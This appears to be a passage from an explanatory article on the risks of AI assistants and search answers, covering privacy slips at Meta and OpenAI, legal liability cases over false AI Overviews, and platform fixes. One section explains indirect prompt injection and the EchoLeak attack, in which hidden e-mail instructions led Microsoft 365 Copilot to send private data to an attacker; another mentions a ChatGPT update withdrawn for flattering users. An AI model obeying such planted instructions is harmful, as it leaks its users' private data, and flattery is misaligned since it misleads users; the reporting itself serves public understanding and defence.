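Although this happened in a standalone app, Meta's existing products made it worse. People could log in with their Instagram account, so an embarrassing question might appear next to a name their friends recognised. Meta later added a clearer warning before people posted.

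OpenAI had a similar problem that summer. ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box to let search engines find it, and thousands of these chats appeared in Google's results. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so of the first press reports and worked to get the chats removed from search results. The chats did not show the user's name unless someone had typed it.

Meta had also fixed a more conventional security flaw in January 2025. A researcher had discovered that Meta's servers did not check whether the person requesting a Meta AI prompt and its reply had written the prompt. Meta said it found no sign that anyone had abused the flaw.

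### Instructions hidden in e-mails and web pages

A language model receives the user's request and the documents it needs to read as one long text. If an e-mail from a stranger contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The sentence can be invisible to a human reader but still be in the text the model processes.

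The danger is greatest when an assistant can read private data, receive text from outsiders and send information out. An assistant in an office program can often do all three as soon as an employer switches it on. A standalone assistant can do them once the user connects an e-mail account, so the same attack can work on it.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker only had to send someone an e-mail containing hidden instructions. If the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail along with the recipient's own files, follow the instructions and send private information to the attacker. The recipient did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

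Aim had told Microsoft about the flaw months before publishing it. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not need to install an update, and said it knew of no customers who had been affected. The fix blocked one method of attack, but models still can't reliably distinguish an instruction from text that merely contains one. So companies also limit what the assistant can do after it has read something harmful, for example by requiring the user to approve a payment, as Meta does with Muse.

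### What large platforms can do about it

A large company has some advantages in dealing with these problems. Google ran AI Overviews as an opt-in trial for a year before making them a default, and it employs clinicians who can review health answers. It also has decades of experience keeping dangerous pages out of its results. Regulators watch large companies more closely than they watch start-ups, and EU law already requires Google Search, Facebook and Instagram to assess the risks they pose to minors and public health.

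A company can also correct an error for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with the Copilot flaw. Google removed the liver answers within days of the Guardian's article. If a hundred websites had printed the same misleading ranges, someone would have had to persuade each one to correct them.

However, OpenAI can do the same with ChatGPT. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A fix also helps only if it covers the whole problem, and removing the liver answers did not cover reworded searches.

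Knowledge of users' ages is the advantage that large platforms have used least. A new chatbot company often has to guess whether it is talking to a child. Google knew that Common Sense Media's test accounts belonged to children. It could have used AI Mode's better crisis detection in AI Overviews, or shown only a helpline and ordinary links when a child's search mentioned self-harm.

### Who is liable for a generated answer

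Search engines in many countries have strong legal protection when they list other people's pages. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for information that someone else provides. EU law protects services that host other people's content until they learn that it is illegal. Generated answers fit both rules poorly because the company's own model writes them.

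In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, the Munich Regional Court ruled on AI Overviews about two publishing companies. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview linked the publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had confused them with unrelated companies.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to the e-mail address they had used, and referred them to an online form. A similar AI Overview still appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. By the time of the judgment, the AI Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

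Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only if it ignored a clear violation. It also pointed to customers' online complaints about the publishers. The court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own content, so Google is directly liable for false statements in it and can't rely on the protection for hosts or search engines. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's three main reasons: Google's AI used its own words, it made claims that no source contained, and the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy.

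Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this too, because the answer made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google must stop repeating most of the disputed claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The company said it would appeal.

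In May 2025 an American court reached a different result for a standalone assistant. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist quickly found that the claim was false. Walters also had not shown that the claim harmed him. Google may find the argument about warnings harder to use for AI Overviews, since many people see these summaries without having chosen to use a chatbot or read a warning.

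Other US cases are testing how far that reasoning goes. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI Overview falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which would be the kind of harm that Walters could not show. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its AI and settled in August 2025, then sued Google. Google failed to have his case dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not make Google liable.

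These cases are about damaged reputations, where the victim can show the court the false statement. Someone who follows bad medical advice has a harder case to make, because they must prove what the answer said and that it caused their injury. In the EU, new product liability rules apply to software sold or supplied after 9 December 2026, and people injured by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the rules do not treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong answer about a liver test is a defect in Google's software or just wrong information.
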